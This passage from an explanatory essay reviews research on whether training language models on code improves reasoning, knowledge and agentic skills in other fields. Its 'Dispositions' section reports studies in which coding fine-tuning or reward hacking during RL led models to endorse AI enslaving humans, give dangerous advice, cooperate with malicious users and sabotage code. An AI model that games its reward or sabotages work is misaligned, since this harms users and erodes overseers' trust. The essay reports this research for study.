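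A more serious problem is that CodePanGu was trained on more data. Petty and colleagues calculate that the PanGu models were trained on about 26.5 billion tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and CodePanGu on about 42 billion. Another 15 billion tokens of news articles might have helped as much as the Python. The models also had slightly different architectures and training settings. The experiment made the conjecture more plausible, but it could not isolate the effect of code.

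### Replacing text and adding to it

There are two ways to put code into a training set. A developer can take out some text to make room, or keep all the text and add code on top. Petty and colleagues did both, with models of 374 million parameters. They started from 132 billion tokens of English web text and used code from public GitHub repositories. For a mixture with half code, the amounts in billions of tokens were:

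| Training set | Text | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Replace, half code | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| Add, half code | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| Text-only control for the add design | 264 | 0 | 264 |

Replacing text with code can show a developer whether, for a fixed amount of computing power, a billion tokens of code help more than the billion tokens of text they displace. But when a model trained this way gets worse at general knowledge, it isn't clear whether the cause is the added code or the missing text.

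The add design removes that ambiguity because every model trains on the same amount of text. A developer who has run out of good text but still has computing power can use it to test whether code is worth adding. On its own, it has the same flaw as the PanGu comparison: the models with code also get more training. The text-only control corrects for this. If the model with added code beats the baseline but not the control, more text would have worked at least as well.

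The researchers trained five models for each mixture and fitted a line to the scores on each task as the share of code rose. These are some of the tasks with a clear trend, which ran in the same direction in both designs:

| What the model has to do | Effect of more code |
|---|---|
| Turn an English sentence into a logical formula | Better |
| Pick the right answer to a long multiplication | Better, though with replacement the scores peaked at 40 to 50 percent code |
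| Rewrite an active sentence in the passive | Worse |
| Tell whether "sharks never attack anybody" means yes or no as a reply to "aren't you afraid?" | Worse |
| Find the meaning that "pyre" and "pyrotechnics" share | Worse |
| Say how many legs a horse has | Worse |
| Decide whether the devil controls a soul that the postal service lost | Worse |

The largest gains with formulas came on sentences that put familiar phrases in new positions. For example, "on the bed" might have described only the object of a sentence during fine-tuning for this task, but described the subject in the test. On the simpler of two formula tests, the fitted line for these cases rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code when code replaces text, and by 16.5 points when code is added to the text. The models with added code were tested only up to half code, and the line rises by about 8 points over that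 range.

More code in pretraining made almost no difference to how often the models' brackets balanced. The researchers therefore concluded that the models had become better at working out who did what to whom, rather than at closing brackets. However, balanced brackets are a crude measure of whether a formula is well formed.

Rewriting sentences in the passive also requires a model to recombine familiar parts, but training on code made models worse at it. So the models had not acquired a general skill of recombination that they could apply to ordinary English. They did worse even when they were trained on as much text as the baseline, so having less text cannot fully explain the harm. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of natural language weakens a model's bias towards the patterns of language.

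They also looked at the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests, and compared the trends with those in randomly shuffled data. For multiple-choice tasks in the replace design, code made the trends vary more between tasks than chance would explain (p = 0.0002). It also raised the upper quartile (p = 0.006), so the tasks that benefited most improved by more than chance would predict. The change in the average was not statistically significant, yet the researchers describe the result as an improvement in aggregate, which seems generous. There is stronger evidence that code changes which tasks a model is good at than that it makes the model better overall.

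### The order of training

Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere pretrained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In their simplest experiment, they replaced different shares of the text with code while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. The smaller model reasoned best with 25 percent code, when its average on eleven language tests was 3.4 percent higher than without code. That relative gain would lift a score of 50 to 51.7. Reasoning held up until code reached 75 percent and then fell sharply. With only code, it was 18.3 percent worse than with only text.

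Factual knowledge declined as the share of code rose. It was 3.4 percent lower with 25 percent code, 31 percent lower with 75 percent and 86 percent lower with code alone. The last drop is unsurprising, since code contains few facts about subjects such as history or geography.

The paper's headline gain in reasoning is larger, at 8.2 percent, but it comes from a two-stage recipe. The model was trained first on equal parts of code and text, then on a mixture that was 90 percent text. This recipe also raised factual knowledge by about 4 percent over a model trained only on text. A model trained on equal parts throughout gained only 3.2 percent in reasoning. Another model, trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text, scored 8.8 percent higher in reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text.

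So a model can train on a large amount of code and still reason better if its training then returns to text. Some of this gain might come from training in two stages rather than from the code. None of the four variants in this comparison trains on text alone in two stages, which would have been the natural control.

Code helped at the end of pretraining as well. Developers often finish with a "cooldown", a short period in which they use more of their best data and make gradually smaller adjustments to the network. A cooldown with 20 percent code improved reasoning by 3.6 percent and factual knowledge by 10.1 percent. Without code, the cooldown didn't improve reasoning and raised knowledge by only 3.1 percent. Code can evidently lower factual knowledge in one training recipe and raise it in another.

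The quality of the code mattered too. For a model trained only on code, replacing a tenth of that code with synthetic Python problems that had formally verified solutions improved language reasoning by 9 percent. The gain was only 2 percent when the two-stage recipe included the same problems.

### How the results have held up

Both later studies found gains in some kinds of reasoning and losses in factual knowledge when code replaced much of the text. The PanGu claim that code does almost no harm to other abilities has therefore not held up as a general rule.

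It is less certain whether the gains persist in much larger models. The recipes ranked in the same order at 2.8 billion parameters as at 470 million, and VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs' performance at non-coding tasks* reports that the researchers expect the findings to hold at larger sizes, which they lacked the resources to test. That is a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than sixty times as many as their largest model. Petty and colleagues warn that little can be learned from models as small as theirs about abilities that only appear with billions of parameters.

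That caution applies to the original conjecture, which was about chain-of-thought reasoning in large models. Ma and colleagues reported that code helped with chain-of-thought reasoning, but the coding model in their comparison also had more data. The controlled experiments make it more plausible that code contributed to GPT-3.5's reasoning, but they don't show how much.

### Which property of code does the work

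Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that most of this research treats code as a single generic ingredient. But code has several properties that might help a model. It has strict syntax, lays out procedures explicitly, and usually has meaningful names and comments. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these properties by damaging them one at a time. They fine-tuned models rather than pretraining them, so their results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

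Researchers assembled 120,000 programming instructions with answers in ten languages, and a set of the same size without code. They then fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on different versions of the data, in 3,331 experiments. Training on code, or on an equal mixture of code and ordinary language, gave the best result on 64 percent of the language tasks and 86 percent of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding. The alternatives were training on language alone and no fine-tuning, so two of the four options contained code. If all four had been equally good, an option with code would still have come first about half the time, so the advantage in language is fairly modest.

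Some of the alterations changed the form of the code, for example by deleting all the spaces and line breaks. Others changed its meaning for a reader by replacing variable names with placeholders and keywords with nonsense words, or by adding comments unrelated to the program. Nearly every alteration lowered the scores, but damaging the structure lowered them more than damaging the meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. Models could learn a good deal from code with absurd comments as long as its regular patterns survived.

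Outside code generation, models often did at least as well with flowcharts or pseudocode, which states the steps of a program informally, as with real code. Numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. Waheed and colleagues infer that an explicit outline of the algorithm matters more than syntax. Among programming languages, Python often did best for language tasks, and Java and Rust for mathematics.

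Syntax may matter more when a model has to use tools. To call one, a model typically writes a short structured message full of brackets, quotation marks and brief names. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), on small models, proposes that pretraining on 65 percent code would favour well-formed calls because such sequences are common in code and rare in prose, and code almost always pairs and orders the symbols correctly. This explanation does not come from a controlled comparison. It is compatible with the finding that code did not improve the brackets in logical formulas, because those models had first been fine-tuned on thousands of correctly formed examples.

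If an explicit outline is what helps, then code is somewhat less special. A flowchart can't be run against a set of tests, yet a model can apparently learn some of the same things from it. Code may therefore be useful in pretraining for a different reason than in RL, where it is useful because a computer can check the result.

### Mixing in code and specialising in it

These experiments support the weakest version of the claim about coding and general intelligence, that training on code can improve some other abilities. They don't support specialising in code. Making code a quarter of Aryabumi and colleagues' plain mixture improved reasoning slightly, but a model trained only on code did worse than one trained without any.

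The best recipe for programming was also not the best for everything else. Among the complete recipes, keeping to equal parts of code and text gave the best programming results. It did 55 percent better at programming than the recipe that returned to text, but 2.5 percent worse on language tasks. That loss is small, but the conflict between the two aims was greater in the larger model.

All three pretraining studies also compare code with general text, much of it from the web, rather than with stronger alternatives such as mathematics or good textbooks. A developer who accepts every benefit reported here could still reasonably build a general model with some code in its training data.

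Poolside could accept this too, because its argument for specialising depends on what a model gains from practising software engineering after pretraining on both text and code.

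## Whether reinforcement learning on code improves other skills

Poolside's founders expect practice on software to improve a model's work in other fields. Several research groups have tested parts of this idea by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its scores on other kinds before and after that training.

### Near, middle and far transfer

A model that has practised repairing Python libraries might get better at writing Java, at solving equations or at drafting a lease. All three would count as transfer, but they would support very different conclusions. It therefore helps to sort the results by how far the test is from the training:

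- Near transfer is improvement on other coding tasks, such as a different programming language, a longer project or an unfamiliar harness.
- Middle transfer is improvement on work that shares exact steps or tools with programming, such as mathematics, logic puzzles, tool use and web browsing.
- Far transfer is improvement on work that depends more on knowledge and interpretation, such as writing, law and decisions that call for judgement.

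The boundary between coding and other skills is rough. Analysing a clinical trial on the command line, for example, is partly programming and partly statistics. Poolside's plan needs far transfer, meaning improvement in skills unlike coding, while Magic's plan to automate AI research might succeed with less of it.

A score can also rise because the model has learned to put its answers in the expected place. Most benchmarks use a program to find the answer in the model's output, so a model that puts it elsewhere gets no credit, even if its reasoning is good. Training can make this mistake more or less common, which changes the score even if the model reasons as before.

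### Other coding tasks

The best evidence for near transfer comes from Mehta and colleagues, who trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. They used 1,000 repository tasks and 700 tasks in which an agent has to produce something on the command line. These are the results on six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
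|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing projects | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Larger new features | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Difficult command-line work | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line work | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
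| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, with up to ten hours per attempt | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero, and the large gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving 5 of 20 tasks instead of 1. The combined result is more convincing, with an average gain of 7.0 points and an interval from 3.0 to 11.0 when the two related Terminal-Bench versions are counted as one. The researchers collected their training tasks before four of the six benchmarks existed, and two of the benchmarks used harnesses that were not used in training.

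The intervals account for uncertainty from the small number of test tasks but not for variation between training runs, because there was only one run. More importantly, the researchers tried only these six benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 3 includes science, hardware and media, but always as computer work that a program can check. The study therefore shows near transfer, but not whether the model also got better or worse at anything else.

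A smaller experiment did test all three distances. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and made three versions of it. Each version practised on 40,000 problems from one field, which was mathematics, code, or questions that require knowledge of a subject. The algorithm and settings were the same each time, so differences between the versions should come from the problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the training on code:

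| Distance | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | HumanEval, short Python functions | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Near | BigCodeBench, programs that use many libraries | 11.2 | 25.3 |
| Near | MBPP, basic Python exercises | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Near | LiveCodeBench, contest problems | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Near | Codeforces, contest problems | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Near | USACO, olympiad problems | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Near | Polyglot, several programming languages | 0.0 | 0.9 |
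| Middle | GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.7 | 70.0 |
| Middle | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| Middle | AMC 2023, competition mathematics | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Middle | AIME 2024, harder competition mathematics | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Far | PubMedQA, medical research | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Far | MedQA, medical examinations | 26.1 | 22.2 |
| Far | FinBench, finance | 52.0 | 47.2 |
| Far | LegalBench, law | 58.6 | 59.1 |
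| Far | TabFact, statements about tables | 66.8 | 66.4 |

Results are uneven even on coding tests. The model gained 14 points on BigCodeBench and lost 12 on HumanEval, although both test Python. Someone who had used only HumanEval would have concluded that training on code made the model worse at programming, but Hu and colleagues found a statistically significant gain across all the coding tests combined.

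### Mathematics and puzzles

In this experiment, training on code did not improve mathematics. Scores on the four tests fell by about one point on average. Training on mathematics, however, raised scores on six of the seven coding tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is the more basic of the two skills. If so, a company that wants its training to improve other skills might do better to start with mathematics.

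They also compared each of 18 released models with the model it was built from, and this comparison favours code. The models trained only on code gained an average of 9.5 points on coding tests and 15.4 points on mathematics.

It is odd for training to help more with a subject it didn't include. A few models with very low starting scores seem to account for much of the average gain. One of them, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 11.4 to 80.1 percent on school mathematics. It also rose from 0.5 to 76.8 percent on basic Python exercises. A coding model that fails nearly all basic exercises is probably not giving its answers in the expected form, and RL may have fixed that. The same model fell from 61.7 to 17.5 percent on legal questions, possibly because it stopped giving those answers in the expected form.

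Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found another sign that form matters. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on 12,000 programming problems. The base version had only the developer's pretraining behind it, and the instruct version had also had fine-tuning on following instructions. Both became better programmers. On other tests their results diverged:

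| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Countdown, reaching a target from given numbers | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Knights and Knaves, finding out who is lying | 17.9 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Zebra puzzles, deduction from a list of clues | 0.3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

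The instruct version improved on four of the five tests, while the base version got worse on four. After looking at the outputs, Li and colleagues suspected that the rigid form of the code data had made the base version's answers inconsistent in format, so the grader could no longer extract them. The base version's one large gain was on Zebra puzzles, where its score rose from almost nothing to 31.2 percent, almost exactly where the instruct version started. Format may explain this gain too, as the model seems to have learned more about presenting an answer than about deduction.

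The instruct version's math gains are also small. It solved one more of the 30 problems in AIME. It solved 15 more of the 500 in MATH500, which could easily be chance. Its 7-point gain on Knights and Knaves is the best evidence in the table for middle transfer.

Training on the Knights and Knaves puzzles raised the base version's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4 percent, whereas training on code had lowered it. Logic puzzles, like code, are easy to check by program, and at least in this experiment they prepared the model better for mathematics than code did.

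The two studies disagree about whether training on mathematics improves coding. Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems lowered the instruct version's average coding score from 72.9 to 65.8 percent, while Hu and colleagues found a gain. The studies used different models, problems and prompts. Because such similar experiments produced opposite results, it would be unwise to infer a general law of transfer from either.

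Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result for code in *SWE-RL*, a Meta project. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on changes people had made to real software projects. Mehta and colleagues describe the reward as a fixed rule that measures how similar the model's patch is to the human one. The training therefore didn't run the code, and a correct patch could score badly if it looked different from the human one.

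The trained model solved 41 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The Meta team also reported gains in five areas outside the training task: writing single functions, using software libraries, predicting what code does, mathematics and general language understanding. The first three are near transfer and mathematics is middle transfer. General language understanding comes closest to far transfer, although the test was a multiple-choice exam. When the team used ordinary fine-tuning on examples instead of RL, the average score on these tasks fell.

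Huan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, RL on mathematics carried over to other domains better than fine-tuning on the same problems. A likely reason is that RL adjusts what the model already tends to write, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from another source. This suggests that the method of training may matter as much as the subject, which is encouraging for RL on code, but equally for RL on mathematics or anything else with a checkable answer.

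### Browsing in Reflection's model

Reflection AI, which predicted that coding ability would transfer to other skills, has reported an example in Beam, its first open model. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, Beam's browsing scores rose during a phase of RL that included no browsing tasks. When it had web access, the model also began finding and querying other language models and using online services that read text from images. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, a far larger scale of RL than in the academic studies.

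Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise says that Beam "organically developed" web browsing, along with tool use and the ability to break problems into parts. But this wasn't a model trained on code alone. The report's chapter on post-training has separate sections on:

- software engineering
- terminal use
- mathematics and science
- competitive programming
- web search
- professional knowledge work
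- general tool use

Web search is on the list, so Reflection evidently also trained that skill directly at some stage. The claim about transfer concerns one phase, and the news report doesn't include what that phase contained or how much the scores rose. If the phase included practice with general tools, that practice could explain an improvement in browsing at least as well as programming could. If the web search training came first, the model could have improved by applying a more careful way of working to a skill it already had.

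It is also difficult to keep browsing out of agentic coding, because coding agents with a network connection look up documentation, as programmers do. Training can therefore involve a good deal of browsing even if none of the tasks are browsing tasks. An improvement in browsing would still be useful, but it would mean that the model had practised browsing as part of programming.

Comparing a training run on only coding tasks with one that also includes other tasks would help settle whether reinforcement learning on code improves other skills. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), a Japanese report on Reflection's announcement of its Beam model, notes that no third party had yet verified the company's performance figures.

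Reflection trained its first model directly on professional knowledge work, which a developer relying only on transfer from code would have little need to do. In its founding essay, the company described both abilities that transfer and a blueprint it could repeat in other fields, and the direct training fits the blueprint. This doesn't show that transfer failed, since direct practice may be more efficient than waiting for it, but the company didn't rely on code alone for its first model.

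### Law, medicine and finance

The evidence on transfer to skills far from coding is thin and mostly discouraging. After training on code, Hu and colleagues' model scored significantly lower on the five knowledge tests combined. Its score rose on medical research questions and hardly changed on law, but fell four or five points on medical examinations and finance. Among the 18 released models, the scores of those trained on mathematics, code or both fell by an average of 0.3 points on the same tests.

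Hu and colleagues think the reason is that programming and mathematics follow a similar pattern of reasoning, while medicine and law follow another. To check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 tasks from each benchmark. Another model then labelled every step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, carrying out a step or verifying. They compared the mixture of steps in two fields with a measure called the Jeffreys divergence,

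$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of steps of type $i$ in the two fields. It is zero when the mixtures are identical. If there were only two types of step, and planning made up 30 percent of the steps in one field and 10 percent in the other, it would be 0.27.

The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge tests, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge tests. On this measure, code is a worse starting point than mathematics for improving at law or medicine. But the measure is crude because it compares only how often a model plans or verifies. A programmer and a lawyer who both verified a tenth of the time would look alike, even if they checked very different things.

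In the same experiment, the version trained on knowledge questions also got worse on the knowledge tests. Its finance score fell from 52.0 to 41.4 percent, a larger drop than code training caused. Code training's failure to improve these scores is therefore weak evidence against code in particular. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may have too little knowledge of medicine or finance for better reasoning to make a difference.

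The programming problems were also short. Hu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, gave the model a problem, ran its program and scored the result. The model did not have to explore a repository or plan a long project. Poolside's founders base their argument on long projects, so they could reasonably reply that these experiments left out the kind of work that matters. Mehta and colleagues' study came closest to such work, but it tested only coding. None of these studies measured writing or practical judgement. Multiple-choice questions about law are a weaker test of far transfer than advising a client whose account of events keeps changing.

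### From office work to programming

Transfer also happens in the opposite direction. In August 2026, two months before their study of coding tasks, the same group at Surge AI published an experiment on office work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long tasks with spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsers. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns with the tools. None of the tasks was software engineering, yet the model improved at it:

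| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, realistic work with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4, calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain of 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 more solved tasks out of 731. It is slightly larger than the 4.7 points that Kimi K2.7 Code later gained on the same benchmark from training on 1,700 coding tasks. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because Kimi started at 60.1 percent and had fewer easy failures left to correct. Still, training on office work evidently improved programming ability.

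This result supports one half of Poolside's argument. If practice with calendars helps a model repair software, the two kinds of work must share some skill, and practice with software might also help a model work with calendars. But the result counts against the other half, that software engineering is specially suited to teaching that skill. A company could teach a model the same skill through office tasks and also make it better at office work.

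Code could still have a practical advantage, because a program can generate hundreds of thousands of coding tasks, whereas people wrote the 363 office tasks one at a time. Each office task also came with a program that inspected the final files and scored several criteria, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the shared skill from work that can't be scored automatically. It suggests that the benefit comes from long, checkable work with tools, of which software is the most plentiful kind.

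There are several reasons for caution. The office tasks included work in a terminal, which overlaps with programming. Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model that was presumably trained on plenty of code. The model may have picked up some of Kimi's programming habits from examples of it handling spreadsheets. The researchers didn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and RL. They did only one training run, as in the later coding study, but this time they did no significance tests. Surge AI sells training data, so it has the same commercial interest in this result as in the coding study.

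A fairer test of whether code is special would train one copy of a model on long coding tasks and another on equally long office tasks, with the same number of attempts and no fine-tuning on another model's work. Both copies would then be tested on programming, office work and a third field, such as law. If the copy trained on code did better in the third field, that would be strong evidence that code is special. If the two did equally well there, the choice between coding and office tasks would depend on which cost less to produce.

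### Knowledge or working habits

RL is a poor way to give a model new knowledge. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research on how little information an RL attempt carries. Their own run used 108 rounds of 128 attempts, or 13,824 in all. A pass/fail score conveys at most one bit, so pass/fail scores for the whole run would convey at most about 1.7 kilobytes, roughly as much as 300 words of plain text. Partial credit conveys somewhat more, but not enough to teach a model employment law. If a model gets better at a legal task after RL on code, it must mostly be making better use of what it had already read.

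The failures of the original Kimi model fit this explanation. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature, so it could do most of the work but left something out. The researchers compared attempts from before and after training and found differences in how the model worked.

One task required default values to work in both named and unnamed functions. The original model wrote code for unnamed functions only and tested it only on those. The trained model started with the named example in the request, then tried other forms. Another task was to write a program that decompressed files, with no reference program to compare it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could create test files and check that they came back unchanged. The training data had contained no compression tasks.

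The trained model also needed fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98. It seems to have spent its effort on better checks, since greater persistence alone would not have reduced the number of steps.

These examples come from tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed. Comparing failures with successes will nearly always find better habits in the successes, so the examples can't show how common the change was. The office study's figures for all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks don't have this problem. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent, although nothing in the office reward mentioned software tests. The average patch also shrank from 416 added lines to 112.

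The corresponding habit in office work was to check a result against something independent. In one task, the original model produced a partial catalogue of 44 books, reread its own file and reported it complete. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

Persistence is harder to attribute to transfer because the office reward encouraged it directly. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making at least six tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the model's greater readiness to attempt and complete tasks.

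What Poolside calls "base intelligence" could plausibly consist of working habits, and these could carry over well beyond coding. An accountant and a programmer both benefit from rereading the request before they hand in the work. But how much a habit of checking helps depends on what the model is able to check. A model that drafts a legal brief can confirm that every case it cites exists. To judge whether the argument would persuade a court, it also needs to know a good deal about courts, which it doesn't get from a habit of checking.

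### Dispositions

There is also clear evidence of far transfer from training on code to how a model behaves towards people. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, the model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none.

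In a control experiment, the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the broad change in behaviour didn't appear. The model had apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the original experiment was that it was deceiving its users.

The experiment used fine-tuning rather than RL, on examples of bad conduct chosen by the researchers. Later work at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL in real coding environments where it could use them. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempted to sabotage code in other tests. Safety training on ordinary conversations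 then made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

Reward hacking can do more harm than waste a training task. If the tests in a coding environment are easy to fool, RL may produce a model that is both a worse programmer and less trustworthy outside programming. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the cheating largely stopped generalising to other misconduct. As with the security class, the effect of the same code depended on what it implied about its writer.

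If training changes a model's disposition on unrelated tasks, that doesn't imply it also improves the model's ability on them. A model can become more deceptive in every kind of conversation without learning anything about medicine, because it already saw many examples of deceptive text in pretraining and further training only has to make such text more likely. The effect also isn't specific to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same broad change in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports.

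## Writing programs as a way to do other work

Even if practice on code doesn't make a model better at accounting, the model might still do the accounts by writing a program. OpenAI's case for coding relies on this possibility. It requires much less transfer than Poolside's case, because the model applies its coding skill to a different job.

### What universal computation guarantees

The most ambitious form of the argument starts from the fact that a computer does everything by running programs. A system that could write any program could therefore make a computer do anything a computer can do. If that includes most cognitive work, a perfect programmer would have general intelligence.

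The theory behind this dates from 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could imitate any other computing machine, given a description of it. Ordinary computers are such machines, apart from their limited memory. The same laptop can run a payroll or play chess, and a language such as Python can express any procedure that any computer can carry out. Some well-defined problems have no such procedure, though they rarely come up in office work. Turing proved, for example, that no single program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

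The theory guarantees that a suitable program exists, but not that a programmer can tell which one it is. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a café will still be in business in five years. One program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is correct. Any beginner can write both, but choosing between them requires information about the café, such as its accounts and its owner's plans, that programming skill doesn't provide.

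The theory also ignores running time. A short program could find the cheapest rota for 50 nurses and 21 weekly shifts by trying every combination, but there are $2^{1050}$ combinations, a number with 317 digits. A useful program has to avoid nearly all of that search, and employers pay programmers largely to find ways to do so.

"Able to write any program" is also ambiguous in the same way as "mastering software engineering". It can mean writing whatever somebody else specifies, or working out what any job requires, which already takes general intelligence. Finding out how much other work a real model can do by writing programs therefore requires experiments.

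### Computing an answer

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model answer questions by writing short Python programs. They used code-davinci-002, the OpenAI model that had prompted the early speculation about code and reasoning. To find how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each, the model gives the three numbers meaningful names, then writes one line that multiplies and one that subtracts. The Python interpreter then runs the program and computes the answer, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

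On a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 72.0 percent right when it wrote programs and 65.6 percent when it reasoned in prose. The researchers then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 61.2 percent with programs and to 23.1 percent with prose. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the errors came mostly from the arithmetic rather than the choice of steps.

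The advantage came from running the code. When the model had to work out its program's result without the interpreter, it got only 23.2 percent of the original problems right. Prose could also gain part of the advantage without code. When the researchers took the most common of 40 answers to each problem, prose reached 78.0 percent and programs 80.4 percent.

Another test asked how many vegetables are in a list of household objects. In the researchers' worked example, the list includes a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower and three fridges. The model picks out the vegetables, using knowledge from pretraining that Python lacks, and the program then adds them up without error. Combining the two raised the model's score from 73.0 to 96.7 percent.

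### Acting through code

Models that use tools often call them one at a time, in a fixed format such as JSON, and wait for each result. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let models write Python instead, a method they call CodeAct. To compare 30 air fares in different currencies, a model that makes fixed-format calls may have to request 30 conversions. A model that writes Python can convert the fares in a loop, store the results and pick the lowest in one action.

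The researchers wrote 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 61 of them with code, 44 with text commands and 43 with JSON. It took 5.5 turns on average with code and 7.7 with text. Each attempt had a limit of ten turns, so part of the gain may come from slower formats running out of turns.

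On simpler tasks with only one tool call, the same model scored 82.7 percent with JSON and 76.7 percent with Python, so the advantage of code came from combining tools. That advantage also depended on the model. Six of the eight open models solved fewer than 5 percent of the 82 tasks in every format, so being able to run Python did little for a model that could not plan the work.

### Keeping programs as skills

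In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. They represented each skill as a program, citing the "universality of programs" as one reason. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote JavaScript to do it. Game messages and programming errors went back to the model, which had four rounds to get the program right. When it tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in the game, the error message led it to make a wooden one.

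If a second copy of GPT-4 judges that the task is complete, the system stores the program in a library with a description. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs, which the new program can call. GPT-4 never changes, so the library holds whatever skills the agent acquires.

To measure what the library was worth, the researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar goals. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed and how many of three attempts succeeded:

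| Goal | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

The library saved a lot of time, though three attempts per goal is a small sample. AutoGPT, another agent built on GPT-4, failed all 12 of its attempts at these goals on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library. One agent can evidently use programs that another has written. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without the library, so most of its ability must have come from GPT-4's knowledge of the game and from the feedback on its programs.

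### What became of these methods

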